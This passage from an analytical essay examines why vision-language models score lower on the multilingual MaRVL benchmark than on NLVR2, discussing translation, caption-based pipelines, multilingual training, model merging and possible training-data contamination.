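The reversal complicates Liu and colleagues' comparison of MaRVL in English with NLVR2. The same comparison using GPT-4V's machine-translated scores would suggest a loss of 5.3 points from unfamiliar content, although GPT-4V had no such loss in the original languages. With the human translation of the Chinese items, the apparent loss falls to 1.5 points. Translation probably also added a little to the 10-point loss found in 2021, even though Liu and colleagues used the human translation for that comparison.

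### Long statements and pairs of pictures

Song and colleagues name two other reasons why MaRVL and NLVR2 are hard. One is complex reasoning. For example, one NLVR2 statement describes a silver stylus and a device with a blue keyboard base and a screen "propped up like an easel", and a model has to check every part of it. GPT-4V is less accurate on longer statements, which helps explain low scores on both tests but not a gap between them, because the statements in the two tests have similar average lengths.

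The other reason is that each item has two pictures, while models had mostly learned from one picture at a time. Song and colleagues therefore had a language model read the statement and write an instruction for each picture, such as to describe the number and colours of the pencils. A vision-language model captioned each picture separately, and a text-only model used the two captions to judge whether the statement was true.

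| Vision-language model | NLVR2, pictures | NLVR2, captions | MaRVL, pictures | MaRVL, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 60.1% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 54.9% | 77.8% | 52.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 60.3% | 70.3% | 53.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4V | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

LLaVA-1.6 gained more than 22 points on both tests. It could evidently recognise much of what was in MaRVL's photographs, even though its original score was close to chance. With captions, none of the four models had a gap of more than 2.3 points between the tests.

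The improvement can't be attributed to the pairs of pictures alone, because for the three open models the method also had a much larger language model, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, do the reasoning, and the captions were in English. But the results count against the idea that these models scored near chance on MaRVL because they couldn't recognise what was in the photographs.

Song and colleagues also tried Chinese captions with Qwen-VL, which was trained on Chinese text with pictures. The captions raised its score on the Chinese items from 72.8% to 73.4%. This gain of about six items is too small to show that captions in the local language capture cultural details better.

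### More languages without more pictures

If unfamiliar language were the only problem, training a model on more languages would close the gap. In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 languages while keeping the total amount of data fixed. They added languages by machine-translating English training data, so the pictures stayed the same.

Adding more languages hardly harmed performance on those already included, and the best overall results came when 25% to 75% of the task-training data was in English. On MaRVL, however, increasing the share of other languages slightly lowered scores. One reason may be that much of the benefit elsewhere came from answering in the right language, which MaRVL's true-or-false format hardly tests. Adding widely used languages such as German and Chinese to the training raised their average over all tasks from 28.5% to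 34.0%, but their average on tasks that didn't depend on the language of the answer fell from 42.9% to 42.4%. The translated data were also noisier than the English originals and contained no new photographs of places like Tamil Nadu.

In *DiM3*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added languages to LLaVA-1.5 without further training by combining it with Emma-500, a text model for hundreds of languages. Both models descend from LLaMA 2. The researchers calculated how each had changed LLaMA 2's parameters and combined the changes, giving more weight in each part to the model that had changed it more. They left the part of LLaVA that processes pictures unchanged. The average on MaRVL rose from 49.8% to 62.9%, which suggests that language was the obstacle, though this evidence may be weaker than it first appears.

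The scores for individual languages are a reason for caution. The merged model scored 79.4% in Swahili, 64.8% in Indonesian, about 54% in Tamil and Turkish, and 54.1% in English. Its text results don't explain the Swahili score, since it did better in Indonesian than in Swahili on both text tests that included the two languages. Without Swahili, the average is 58.8%.

The gain also depended on how Wang and colleagues standardised the weights. With a different method, the MaRVL score fell to 51.3%, while the score on MaXM, a test with open-ended questions in several languages, barely changed. In the main comparison, five models scored exactly 49.37% in Swahili, probably because each gave the same answer to every item. Some of the merged model's improvement may therefore come from answering both "true" and "false" rather than from understanding more of the statements.

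### Generalisation or familiar material

There seem to be no published MaRVL scores for the leading models of 2026. Wang and colleagues also merged a newer model, Qwen3-VL, but tested it only on questions about African cultures. So the most recent MaRVL scores are for descendants of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and the highest scores here are PaliGemma 2's from 2024.

If a current model had no gap, it might have learned to handle concepts, photographs and languages that were rare or absent in its training data. Or its training data might include many photographs of jallikattu with Tamil captions. The model would then be just as useful to a Tamil speaker, but MaRVL would no longer involve much of a shift for it, and its score would be weak evidence of how it would handle something new. The developers' web data might also have included MaRVL itself, which has been public since 2021. Song and colleagues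 note that they don't know whether GPT-4V was trained on either test.

Having seen MaRVL's text wouldn't by itself help a model much, because the model would need to have memorised both the answers and which pair of photographs each one belonged to.

GPT-4V's drop after translation is consistent with such memorisation, since remembering a Turkish sentence helps less once it is translated into English. The experiment with captions is evidence against it. GPT-4V saw one picture at a time, and the text-only GPT-4 saw the statement but neither picture. No model saw the whole item, yet the score rose slightly, to 82.9%. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4V's success, though it could have seen many similar photographs.

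The evidence against exposure is better for PaliGemma. Beyer and colleagues kept their test datasets out of the training mixture and removed near-duplicates of the test images from it. Steiner and colleagues used the same data set-up for PaliGemma 2, so it probably reached 90.6% without training on MaRVL's photographs at that stage. Both teams started from an existing image encoder and language model, whose earlier training this filtering didn't cover. The encoder was trained on 40 billion pairs of images and text, which may have included some of the photographs. If so, they would have come with ordinary web captions, not MaRVL's statements and answers.

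Researchers could easily test for memorised answers by rearranging MaRVL's photographs. Each statement comes with eight photographs, which could be put into new pairs and labelled by native speakers. A model that relied on remembered answers would do worse on the new pairs, while one that understood the statements should score about the same. Testing the model on new photographs and statements about the same concepts, made after its training ended, would also show whether it depended on having seen the original photographs.

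Neither test would show whether a model was already familiar with jallikattu or could cope with unfamiliar events. Researchers would have to control the training data to find out, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did when they removed sketches and paintings from CLIP's. They could remove pictures and text about a random half of MaRVL's concepts, train a model on the rest, and compare its accuracy on the two halves. Training a second model with the other half removed would let them cancel out any difference in difficulty between the halves. If accuracy hardly fell on the removed concepts, the model would be generalising, at least to the extent that the statements require knowing the concept.

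Counting concepts in the training data would take less compute than training large models twice, but outsiders can't count them for PaliGemma because some of its training datasets are private.
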